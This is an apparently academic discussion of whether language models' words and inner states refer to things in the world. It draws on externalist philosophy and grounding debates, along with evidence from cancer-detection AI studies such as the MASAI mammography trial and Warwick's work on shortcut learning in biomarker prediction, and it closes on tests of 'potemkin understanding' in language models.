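A model's input might also be more than form. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a logic student named Luke. All he has ever read about the mathematician Peano is the sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", which is false because the proof was Gödel's. When Luke texts the claim to a friend, he writes something false about Peano. His word "Peano" therefore refers to Peano, even though his one substantial belief fits Gödel. If ants crawling through sand left tracks that looked just like Luke's message, the tracks would not be about anybody.

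Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference lies in the history of the word. Unlike the ants, Luke belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back, through many intermediaries, to Peano himself. This is a version of externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

Putnam supported this claim with an example about trees. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech and know no facts that distinguish the two. If one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", she is still wrong. Her word "beech" refers to beeches because others in her community have used it for beeches and because she defers to people who know trees.

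Tyler Burge extended the idea from the reference of words to the content of thoughts. He imagines a patient who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, but comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is a disease of the joints, and the patient accepts the correction. Burge argues that the patient had a false belief about arthritis. If he had been thinking of some other condition that can occur in thighs, the doctor would have had nothing to correct. The patient therefore had the concept of arthritis even though he misunderstood the disease. So people can have a concept despite gaps in the inference part of the checklist, at least if they defer to those who know better.

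Mandelkern and Linzen use this background to argue against the claim that models have only form to work with. A model's input consists of words people used to talk about things, and those words have a history whether or not the model has access to it. Luke has no access to the history of "Peano" either, and he is wrong about the person it leads back to. If a model trained on his sentence repeats that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, it has produced a falsehood about Peano, provided the model counts as a member of the speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen regard whether it does as the central question and do not claim to have settled it.

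One doubt is that "Peano" may refer to Peano only when a speaker intends it to. If this means that speakers must intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, the requirement is wrong, because Luke would then have referred to Gödel. A more modest requirement is that speakers intend, at least implicitly, to use the word as their community does. Small children manage this without any theory of language, but ants don't have such intentions. Whether language models do depends on whether intending requires consciousness, goals of one's own or a representation of oneself, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open. They also mention Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who avoid the issue by arguing that models' words refer even though models are not members of the community, because the models are causally sensitive to whether their data are intelligible.

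Mandelkern and Linzen close with the example of Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber where his only contact with the world is a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He eventually writes competent English. They expect that most people would say he can refer to Peano. He probably can, but he also has a human brain and can want to get out of the chamber. The example is good evidence that reference does not need ordinary sensory contact, but it leaves open whether reference needs something else that Izzy has and a model lacks.

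A more serious limit is that inherited reference requires very little. The word "cancer" on a hospital leaflet refers to cancer, but nobody thinks the leaflet has the concept. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models can inherit reference but objects that a chain of past uses does not explain how a model uses the inherited connection. A model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas and use the information relevant to each. Rhee explains this by arguing that training turns patterns in people's talk about things into stable numerical relations inside the model, which he describes as a derivative form of reference that involves no human understanding. These relations distinguish a model from a leaflet, whose words have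 the same history but do not guide any behavior.

### Acquiring the function of tracking something

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a language model's inner states, rather than its words, could be about anything outside the text. These states are vectors, which are long lists of numbers, so they call this the vector grounding problem. They distinguish the kind of grounding at issue, which they call referential, from four others that researchers often confuse with it, such as links between words and sensory representations, or agreement between speakers on what they mean. In their view, those four only connect representations to other representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

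They propose two conditions, drawn from mainstream theories of how brain states come to represent things. The inner state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must have kept that state, through evolution, learning or training, because carrying the information was useful. The second condition makes error possible by giving the state a function it can fail to perform. Smoke from a theatre machine is not a mistake, because smoke has no such function, but certain neurons in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges and misrepresent when they fire without one.

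Language models get the information through people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but our thoughts about it are still about uranium, even though they come from teachers, books and news reports. A model trained on such reports is one more link in the chain of testimony. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a model differs from any animal in depending completely on people's contact with the world.

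The usefulness condition is harder to meet, because a language model's immediate job is to predict the next piece of text, and it can succeed or fail at that regardless of how the world is. Coelho Mollo and Millière turn to the training on human feedback described earlier, in which raters often have instructions to prefer truthful answers. If some inner state helps a model to answer correctly that a benign tumour does not spread to other organs, and training preserves or strengthens the state for that reason, then the state has a job that depends on tumours. It misrepresents them when it leads to a wrong answer. The state can be about tumours even if the model is not accurate, just as a prey animal's alarm state is about predators even though the animal often reacts when none are there.

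They suggest, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps predict the next move.

On this account, a body and a camera matter less than Searle's critics assumed. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network trained on a complete recording of everything that millions of people have ever seen, heard and done. It would learn to continue such recordings perfectly, but it would have no more contact with the world than a language model has. Connecting a language model to a robot does not help either if a separate program moves the limbs. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more interested in recent robot models that are trained on images, language and movement together. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they make actions succeed.

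This argument has the same weakness as the claim that feedback supplies norms, because training follows the raters' preferences whether or not they are right. Training might therefore preserve states that track what raters approve of rather than what is true. Approval and truth coincide fairly well when raters check answers against reliable sources, but otherwise the state's function is uncertain. Even if training rewards truthfulness in general, much more is needed to show that one particular state has the function of tracking cancer.

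Wojciech Kryszak, a reader who commented on the blog post, raises a different problem, which is that engineers also tune the inner states of an ordinary industrial controller so that it guides behaviour successfully. If that is enough, many simple devices have states with content. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this without much difficulty, since they say explicitly that having such states does not amount to having a mind or understanding language. But then their account, like Mandelkern and Linzen's, covers only the reference part of the checklist.

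### The word "cancer" and the number 0.93

Applied to the same two cases, the three accounts disagree about which system has the better claim.

| | "Cancer" in a language model | "Tumour, 0.93" from a detector |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role (Piantadosi and Hill) | Has much of the meaning, but lacks parts that depend on sight and touch | Has almost none |
| Inherited reference (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Refers, if the model belongs to the speech community | The label refers through the people who chose it; the number inherits nothing |
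| Function from training (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Refers, if training kept an inner state because it tracks cancer | Refers, if training kept an inner state because it tracks tumours |

A language model connects "cancer" with biopsies, metastasis, chemotherapy, fear and screening programmes, so according to conceptual role theory it has much of the word's meaning. Someone who has felt a lump or seen a tumour on a slide has further connections that the model lacks. The detector draws no conclusions from the number it outputs, so on the same theory the number means almost nothing.

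Inherited reference also favours the language model, but for different reasons. The model's word "cancer" comes from centuries of use by patients and doctors. The detector has never taken part in a conversation. If a programmer makes its screen show "tumour", the word refers to tumours because the programmer's community uses it that way, and it would refer to them just as well if it were printed above an empty box on a paper form.

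The third account reverses the order. Tumours affect the X-rays that pass through a body, the X-rays produce the image, and the network's errors during training depend on whether a tumour was there. This causal chain is much shorter than the language model's, and the training reward is much less diffuse because the task concerns a single condition. So there may be a stronger case that the detector has an inner state *about* tumours, even though it has no concept of cancer by anyone's standards. But if the labels record only what radiologists thought, the state may have the function of predicting their opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière also warn that a network trained on images needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. For example, if the detector learned to rely on a mark on the film, its state tracks the mark.

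According to the original argument, the detector fails because its state does not refer to anything. On the present account, by contrast, the state does refer, but the detector lacks everything else, above all the inferences that would make the state a concept. The language model is more likely to have those inferences than to have its own connection to the disease.

### Whether borrowed grounding is grounding

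In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) reject all three replies. They argue that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. People have already connected words to things by seeing, handling and arguing about them. Models then learn regularities in how people describe the world, not regularities in the world itself. A model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" has learned that people write this, and a human reader turns the string into a claim about a city.

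They set the argument out in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes collections of things and the relations between them. Take a person with a question, h. Let P_human(h) be the set of claims that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that readers find in the model's output. The output is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, if it contains no claim that the sources do not support. Suppose the sources support only "malignant tumours may spread", while the model adds that benign ones usually spread too. The extra claim breaks the condition, and Floridi and colleagues call it a hallucination. Since a model cannot check its output against anything except more text, they expect such failures to be a permanent feature of its design.

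The condition tests whether an answer agrees with its sources, which is different from whether its words refer to anything. Even some correct answers fail it. In one of their examples, a customer-service chatbot correctly answers a question about Python programming, which the company's documents don't cover. Luke's message about Peano would also fail, even though his word refers.

The argument about grounding depends on another part of the framework, an arrow from people to the world that stands for experience. The diagram has no such arrow for models. Floridi and colleagues say that the arrow plays a mainly conceptual role, so the mathematics represents their view of grounding but does not prove it. They have to defend that view with philosophical arguments. They reply to Piantadosi and Hill that human conceptual roles rest on bodily experience and on practices of giving reasons, which models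 lack. They reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière that any inner state of a model that tracks the world does so parasitically, through people who made the connection first.

Nobody in this debate denies that a model's connection to the world depends on people. Rhee calls a model's reference derivative, and Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a chain that runs through people at every point. The disagreement is over whether a borrowed connection counts. Floridi and colleagues accept that "indirect testimony" can connect a person to Paris without a visit, so borrowing cannot be a fault in itself. They could add that a person who reads about Paris has seen other cities and walked down other streets, while a model has no experience of its own to build on. This difference is real, and is much the same as Harnad's worry about the dictionary, but it shows only that models lack the usual human route to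 reference, not that there is no other route.

Floridi and colleagues are less convincing on images. They class picture files as human-made content, so they conclude that a model trained on pictures still works within a world of representations. That may be fair for a holiday photograph with a caption, but the pattern that matters in a CT scan comes from the patient's tissue, and often no one has noticed it. Calling this human content ignores where the information comes from. They also hold that a robot with rich sensors would only process representations and would lack the experiential access that people have, so their argument ultimately requires experience for grounding. This gives externalists, who think that reference can occur without experience, a different definition of grounding more than a reason to change their minds.

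The same holds for models that search the web, run programs and act on the results. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent as a system that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt. Floridi and colleagues count whatever a tool returns as further content. Coelho Mollo and Millière think feedback that depends on how an action turned out could give an inner state a function, but they add that it is then unclear which part of the system would have the content.

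### What comparisons with human concepts can test

The conceptual role account rests on the claim that text contains enough information to recover how human concepts relate to one another and to the structure of the things they are about. Experiments can test this claim, but they cannot decide between definitions of grounding.

Colour is a natural test case because a text-only model has never seen any. Coelho Mollo and Millière report an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) showed language models some colour words with their RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue (red is [255, 0, 0]). Patel and Pavlick then asked the models for the codes of colours that were not among the examples, and GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, did well. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the distances between colour words inside language models with the distances between colours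 in a space designed to reflect human perception, and found that the two structures corresponded.

Liétard and colleagues (2021) found similar results for geography. They tried to predict the coordinates of cities, and whether two countries share a border, from models' internal representations. Every model gave better results than chance, and larger models did better than smaller ones. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023) compared 12 models trained only on text with 14 trained only on images. They could fit a fairly simple linear mapping from one kind of internal space to the other, and the match improved as the models grew. Since neither group was trained on the other's kind of data, the most likely source of the shared structure is the world that people photograph and write about, though people's choices of what to photograph and describe must also play a part.

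These models are old, but inferring reference from such results is a problem for newer models too. Suppose a model represents four directions as points on a plane: north at (0, 1), south at (0, −1), east at (1, 0) and west at (−1, 0). North is 2 units from south and √2, or about 1.41, from both east and west. If we swap east and west, every distance stays the same, so the structure fits the world equally well either way and doesn't determine which point stands for east.

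Patel and Pavlick drew small grid worlds in text characters and gave language models a few examples that paired positions with words for directions. GPT-3 could extend the pairings to new grids, and even to rotated worlds. So a model can have the relations and still need a few examples to attach them to particular directions. Piantadosi and Hill seem right to take this as a sign that the relations were already in place, but critics can also correctly say that something was missing until the model was given examples.

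A language has far more than four words, and most swaps would break some of the relations between them. "East", for example, is also related to "sunrise" and "Japan". A rich enough network of words might fit the actual world much better in one way than in any other, leaving little doubt about what its parts correspond to. But correspondence is weaker than reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that mappings between two sets of things are easy to find, and they hold that reference also requires the right causes and history. Twin Earth is a problem here too, because a network learned on one planet would fit the other equally well.

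Other comparisons use people's judgements as the standard. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Grand and colleagues (2022), in which the positions of words in a model's internal space reflected scales such as small to big and safe to dangerous. They also report that models trained on more than text match human judgements better than text-only models. However, Floridi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jones, Bergen and Trott in which models that take images as input were sensitive to some pictorial features but differed from people on what one can do with an object and how it is oriented.

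In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Xu and colleagues compare language models with human ratings of the non-sensory, sensory and motor features of words, and consider the effect of visual training. Separating these kinds of feature is useful because an overall score could hide the fact that text conveys how dangerous a thing is far better than how it feels in the hand. *From Tokens to Thoughts*, by Shani and colleagues, also from 2025, compares how models and people group items.

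How researchers score the match between human and model ratings also matters. Suppose people rate three words 5, 4 and 2 for how strongly they involve sight, and a model rates them 4, 3 and 1. The correlation is 1, even though every model rating is a point too low, because correlation ignores a constant difference. Even if the ratings matched exactly, the model might have based them on a representation of the thing each word refers to, or it might have learned what people tend to say when asked for such ratings.

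Neither explanation settles what the word refers to. A forester and a city-dweller would rate "elm" very differently, yet both refer to elms. English speakers long grouped whales with fish, but they were still referring to whales. The inhabitants of Earth and Twin Earth would give identical ratings for "water" while referring to different liquids. Similar ratings are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for shared reference. They are better evidence about conceptual role, and so about the inference part of the checklist.

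A person blind from birth can learn from others that blood and ripe tomatoes are red, and that drivers must stop at a red light. On the externalist view, she refers to red when she says any of this, just as Putnam's city-dweller refers to elms. Her knowledge can show what people can learn about colour from testimony without sight, but not that language alone would have been enough. She has handled tomatoes, bled from cuts and waited at crossings with people who could see the light, whereas a text-only model has learned about all of these from text.

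## What cancer-detection systems have learned

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that whether a detector's inner state is about tumours depends on what training selected that state to track. The argument from the tumour detector does not address this question, because it takes for granted that the program can recognise tumours. Studies of working systems give some idea of what those systems recognise, but the studies that matter most to patients do not.

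### The MASAI trial

The clearest evidence that cancer detectors are useful comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, the usual practice in Sweden. In the other group, a commercial program first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows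 AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity* adds that the program was trained, validated and tested on more than 200,000 scans.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so a good screening programme has few of them.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
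|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. That fits the 29% increase reported in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, which also reports that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%.

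The trial did not establish that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), but Gommers and colleagues present that comparison as descriptive only.

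MASAI tested radiologists and software working together, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Its results are good grounds for using the program, but they do not show what the program responds to. A program that relied on a harmless feature of the breast could have produced the same results if that feature happened to accompany tumours throughout the Swedish screening programme. To find out whether a program detects tumours or such a feature, researchers need to test it on mammograms that show one without the other.

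### Predicting a mutation from what accompanies it

Researchers at the University of Warwick looked for such cases in another kind of detector, which analyses microscope images of tumour tissue. Pathologists stain thin slices of a tumour and examine them to judge what kind of cancer it is. The choice of drug often also depends on a biomarker, such as a mutation in a particular gene, which normally takes a separate molecular test to find. Developers have trained networks to predict biomarkers from the stained slide instead, which would be faster and cheaper.

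Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined these predictors in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They measured which biomarkers tend to occur together and which go with other features of the tumour. Then they trained networks to predict one biomarker at a time and checked whether the predictions were still accurate among patients who matched on an accompanying feature.

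In colorectal cancer, tumours with microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which errors accumulate in repetitive stretches of DNA, often also have a mutation in the gene BRAF. A network trained to predict BRAF mutations can therefore do well by detecting the tissue changes that go with MSI. When Dawood and colleagues looked separately at tumours with and without MSI, the BRAF predictions became much less accurate, and the same happened to MSI predictions when they separated tumours by BRAF status. The difference matters for treatment, because MSI is a reason to give immunotherapy, while a BRAF mutation calls for different drugs.

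The study's measure of accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It can be defined without the curve. Pick one tumour with the mutation and one without it at random. The AUROC is the probability that the network gives the mutated tumour the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋),

where s₊ and s₋ are the two scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

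The measurements below come from the researchers' exchange with their reviewers in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*. TP53 is a gene that often mutates in cancer, and ER is the oestrogen receptor, which helps determine breast cancer treatment. Grade is a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks.

| What the network predicted | AUROC, all grades together | AUROC within a grade |
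|---|---|---|
| TP53 mutation, breast cancer | 0.84 | About 0.73 |
| ER status, breast cancer, White patients only | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |
| TP53 mutation, endometrial cancer | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53 mutation, endometrial cancer, second patient collection | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |

The reviewers asked whether differences between groups of patients could explain these falls, and whether better models would avoid them. The analysis of White patients partly answered the first question, since the fall remained when the patients were more alike. To answer the second, the researchers added models built on TITAN, a large network already trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathologists' reports. The same pattern appeared in these models and in one that learned to predict several biomarkers at once.

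A network that predicted TP53 mutations scored 0.70 on high-grade endometrial tumours from the collection it trained on, but only 0.36, worse than guessing, on high-grade tumours from the second collection. When a mutated tumour from the second collection was paired with a non-mutated one, the network usually gave the non-mutated tumour the higher score. The researchers attribute the fall to a difference between the collections in how strongly TP53 mutations were associated with high grade. That can't be the full explanation, because every tumour in this comparison was high-grade. Perhaps the network was responding to finer differences in appearance that the grading system ignores.

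A simpler comparison measures how much the network adds to what a pathologist already knows. University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* gives figures for some biomarkers of just over 80% for the AI systems and about 75% for tumour grade alone. Since the study reports AUROCs, these are probably AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.75, not the percentage of tumours classified correctly. For those biomarkers, a rating that pathologists make anyway could provide most of the network's apparent skill.

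Part of the drop to 0.73 within grades for breast cancer, however, may be due to training a separate network on each grade, which left each with fewer examples to learn from. A score of 0.73 is also well above guessing, so the networks picked up something related to TP53 besides grade, which might be an effect of the mutation itself or another feature that accompanies it. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies published up to March 2026, concludes that ordinary slides do contain molecular information that AI models can extract. The Warwick results are compatible with this conclusion because they concern which information a model uses.

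### A shortcut in numbers

A shortcut can produce a respectable score. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 tumours, some with a visible marker, M. Half of the tumours with M carry a certain mutation, but only one in 20 of the others do.

| | Mutation | No mutation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With M | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Without M | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

A system that responds only to M will report a mutation in all 200 tumours with M and in none of the 800 without it. It correctly identifies 100 of the 140 mutated tumours (71%) and 760 of the 860 non-mutated ones (88%). For a system that only answers yes or no, the AUROC is the average of these two rates, or about 0.80. But within each group, the system gives every tumour the same answer, so it cannot distinguish mutated from non-mutated tumours and its AUROC is 0.5.

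Plain accuracy would not have been a better guide, because the system gives the right answer for 860 of the 1,000 tumours, and a program that always answered "no mutation" would also get 860 right.

Suppose a second hospital also has 200 tumours with M, but only 20 of them carry the mutation, while 120 of the other 800 do. The system detects 20 of 140 mutations (14%) and correctly clears 680 of 860 non-mutated tumours (79%). Its AUROC falls to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, though the system has not changed.

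A real network may combine M with signs of the mutation itself. Its AUROC would then also fall within the groups, because M was contributing useful information, but it would stay above 0.5. A fall in accuracy within subgroups therefore shows that a system relies on the accompanying feature, but not that it relies on that feature alone. Researchers can also only divide patients by features that someone recorded.

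### Hospitals, glass slides and demographics

Researchers had already found this problem in the late 2010s, when networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could identify which hospital an image came from. This helped them predict pneumonia because it was much more common at some hospitals than at others. The review *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E* (2022) cites a similar finding from 2021, that networks could predict which site had supplied a tissue image in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection that the Warwick team also used.

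Cancer-detection systems sometimes learn shortcuts that surprise experts. SciTechDaily's *What AI Learned From Cancer Slides Shocked Researchers* describes a Harvard Medical School-led study of four pathology models and 20 cancer types. The models extracted information about patients' race, gender and age from the tissue, which pathologists do not expect to be able to do, and relied on patterns linked to these traits when making a diagnosis. Accuracy differed between demographic groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks. The researchers developed a training method that considerably reduced these gaps.

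Other developers identify a shortcut in advance and try to remove it. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* describes how Bustos and colleagues did this for unwanted variables that included the project an image came from and the glass slide it was on. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the unwanted variable from the first network's internal activity, and the first network's error rises whenever the prediction is correct. To lower that error, the first network has to find cues that carry less information about the unwanted variable.

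The same review warns that "AI models learn the labels they are given." Laboratories test for MSI in several ways, and for biological reasons these tests sometimes give different results on the same tumour. A network that has learned to predict one test's results perfectly will then appear to make mistakes when judged by another. So even when a system uses no shortcut, it can be unclear whether it detects a property of the tumour or predicts the result of a particular test.

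### Diseases absent from training

A detector trained on labels can only choose among those labels, so one trained only on adenomas and healthy tissue cannot report a lymphoma. Not all systems that learn from images have this limit. *Artificial intelligence (AI) capable of identifying uncommon gastrointestinal pathologies* (Xi, 2026) summarises work by Dippel and colleagues, who tested several models on stomach and bowel biopsies with uncommon conditions that the models had not been trained to detect. The best model detected unfamiliar cancers with high accuracy but missed some subtle tissue changes.

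A system can do this by learning what common tissue looks like and flagging whatever departs from it. In a simple version, a network f turns each image into a point, and the score of a new image x is its distance from the nearest training image:

a(x) = minᵢ ‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖.

Suppose, for illustration, that healthy tissue lies at (1, 1) and ordinary inflammation at (4, 1). A rare cancer at (2, 5) is about 4.1 units from the nearest known point, so the system flags it. An early abnormality at (1, 1.5) is only 0.5 units from healthy tissue, so the system treats it as normal. We would expect such a method to produce the kind of misses Xi mentions, because a subtle change is by definition close to something familiar.

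A system's ability to flag tissue unlike anything in its training images counts against the claim that a learning system can only repeat the categories people gave it. But "unlike anything in training" is a much less specific category than cancer. A fold in the tissue or an unusual stain might also be far from every training image, and a score for unfamiliarity alone would not distinguish them from a tumour. The system can only pass the slide to a pathologist, who knows what makes a growth malignant and can check whether the cells of an unfamiliar one are dividing too fast or invading the tissue around them.

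### Learning where pathologists look

A slide can contain billions of pixels, and only a tiny part of it may show evidence of cancer, so pathologists scan it at low magnification and zoom in on whatever looks suspicious. In Live Science's *AI trained to 'think' like human pathologists*, Zhi Huang of the University of Pennsylvania compares this to a search-and-rescue helicopter surveying the landscape before it swoops in. His team trained a system on these search habits as well as on descriptions of the tissue.

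For *Pathology-CoT*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) recorded eight pathologists at Stanford as they looked for colorectal cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The recordings cover 137 slides and 10.6 hours of viewing. Software reduced each stream of mouse movements to a list of steps, each either a broad inspection at low magnification or a quick look at high magnification. For each region the pathologist had examined, a model that takes both images and text drafted an explanation of what the region contained and why it was worth looking at. Two other pathologists then accepted, edited or rejected the drafts.

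The resulting system, Pathology-o3, works in two stages. A predictor trained on the recorded behaviour proposes regions of a new slide, and a general-purpose model describes each region and combines the descriptions into a diagnosis. It found every positive slide in the Stanford test set, while OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model from 2025, found 87.5%. On 321 slides from Sweden, made with different scanners, Pathology-o3 still found 97.6% of the positive slides. However, only 62.9% of the slides it flagged were positive. Exame's *IA aprende a 'pensar' como médicos e melhora busca por câncer* (2026) explains that the design prioritises finding regions that deserve a closer look, which may contribute to the false alarms.

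The Swedish result suggests that the system learned a way of searching that still works on a different scanner. Wang and colleagues make the larger claim that their data capture how expert pathologists think. The recordings show where the experts looked, but a model produced the explanations by working backwards from those places. The reviewing pathologists left over 80% of the text unchanged and typically took about 10 to 12 seconds to check a step. A pathologist can agree that an explanation is sensible without having reasoned that way, so the explanations are probably good descriptions of tissue but weaker evidence of how the eight pathologists reached their conclusions.

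It is also unclear whether searching like a pathologist is the best method for a machine. The comparison left out specialised systems that examine every patch of a slide, on the grounds that they cannot learn from human viewing behaviour. According to Exame, the team wanted to know whether a human search strategy could improve general-purpose models, not whether it could outperform the specialised systems. The strategy raised both the share of positive slides found and the share of alarms that were correct across several general-purpose models.

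### When a cue fails

Fayyaz Minhas, who led the Warwick research, says that current models rely on shortcuts "rather than genuine biological understanding" (University of Warwick). There is good evidence that the models his team tested rely on shortcuts. But a network that responded only to BRAF mutations, and not to features that tend to occur with them, would still lack biological understanding. It would only be better at recognizing the mutations and perhaps at referring to them.

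Shortcuts in these models also do not show that every learning system must use them. A network that tracks M learned the wrong property because tracking M was the easiest way to reduce its error on its training data. Different data or a different error formula can change what a network learns, as the adversarial training and the Harvard work illustrate, though neither removes every shortcut. Dawood and colleagues conclude that better predictors will have to learn which biomarkers cause which changes in tissue. They did not test such a method, and the data for it would be hard to collect because it would have to include tumours with every relevant combination of biomarkers.

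The distinction between a shortcut and legitimate evidence can also be unclear. Nobody can see a gene on an ordinary stained slide, so a person or program predicting a mutation from one must rely on indirect signs. Some signs are effects of the mutation, while others tend to appear alongside it for other reasons. Effects are usually more reliable when the population changes, but they can mislead too, since different mutations may have the same effect.

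Clinicians use both kinds. A pathologist who expects a particular biomarker because the tumour is high-grade is using the same association as the network. In the MASAI trial, two radiologists working without AI found a smaller share of the cancers than radiologists working with it. Human readers do not generally recognise cancer by a purer method than machines do.

Pathologists and cancer-detection systems differ in what they can do when a cue fails. Kim Branson, a co-author of the Warwick study, compares predicting a BRAF mutation from MSI to predicting rain by looking at umbrellas. The method fails in a city where people carry umbrellas against the sun. A visitor who knows why people carry umbrellas can work out what has gone wrong and look at the clouds instead. Similarly, if a tumour looks as if it has MSI but the case does not fit, a pathologist can order a molecular test, because she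 knows that the tumour's appearance and the mutation are different things and that the choice of drug depends on the mutation. She may fail to notice the problem, since doctors under time pressure often rely on an association without thinking about its cause.

The Warwick networks have no such alternative. They still produce scores within a group where the cue carries no information, and it took a study of 8,221 patients to discover how much less useful those scores were. Engineers could add a warning for unfamiliar images or a rule that sends doubtful cases for testing. But with a fixed rule, the engineers have already done the reasoning, much as MYCIN's programmers did. A system would need the inference part of the checklist to decide for itself that a cue is unreliable in this particular patient and which test would resolve the doubt. A language model can at least put such a decision into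 words when asked a medical question.

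## Tests of whether language models can use the concepts they define

When a language model correctly explains why a malignant tumour is dangerous, it may have some grasp of the disease, or it may be following the wording of thousands of similar explanations in its training data. The explanation alone cannot tell us which. A test result supports the claim that a model has a concept only if a model without the concept would probably have got a different result. A ratio measures the strength of that support:

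P(result | the model has the concept) / P(result | the model lacks it).

To test whether a model has a concept, experimenters have to find questions that it would answer differently if it had only memorised phrases about the concept. They have this problem whether they regard success as part of understanding or only as a sign of it. To take invented figures, suppose a model with the concept of metastasis would define the word correctly 95% of the time, and a model that had only memorised textbook phrases would do so 94% of the time. A correct definition is only about 1.01 times as likely from the first model as from the second, so it is very weak evidence that a model has the concept. If the two models would correctly pick out cases of metastasis from unpublished medical notes 90% and 30% of the time, success is three times as likely from the first model, and is therefore stronger evidence.

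### Explaining a rhyme scheme and following it

Exams are usually a good test of whether people understand a concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) think this is because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so a few good questions are enough to expose the misunderstanding.

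Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function that assigns 1 to everything that counts as a correct use under that interpretation and 0 to everything else. They call the correct interpretation f*. A set of questions is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with f* on those questions must be f* itself. Nothing guarantees the same for a model, which may misunderstand the concept in a way no person would. A model that agrees with f* on the keystone but not elsewhere has what they call potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

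Researchers tested whether seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could use the concepts they defined. The test covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models first had to define each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. They then had to classify examples (such as deciding whether a pair of words is a slant rhyme), generate examples that met certain conditions, and edit examples, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part. The researchers counted failures only for concepts that the model had defined correctly.

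In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to write text in that scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme, but it correctly answered that they did not when asked whether they rhymed.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | About 27% |
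| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

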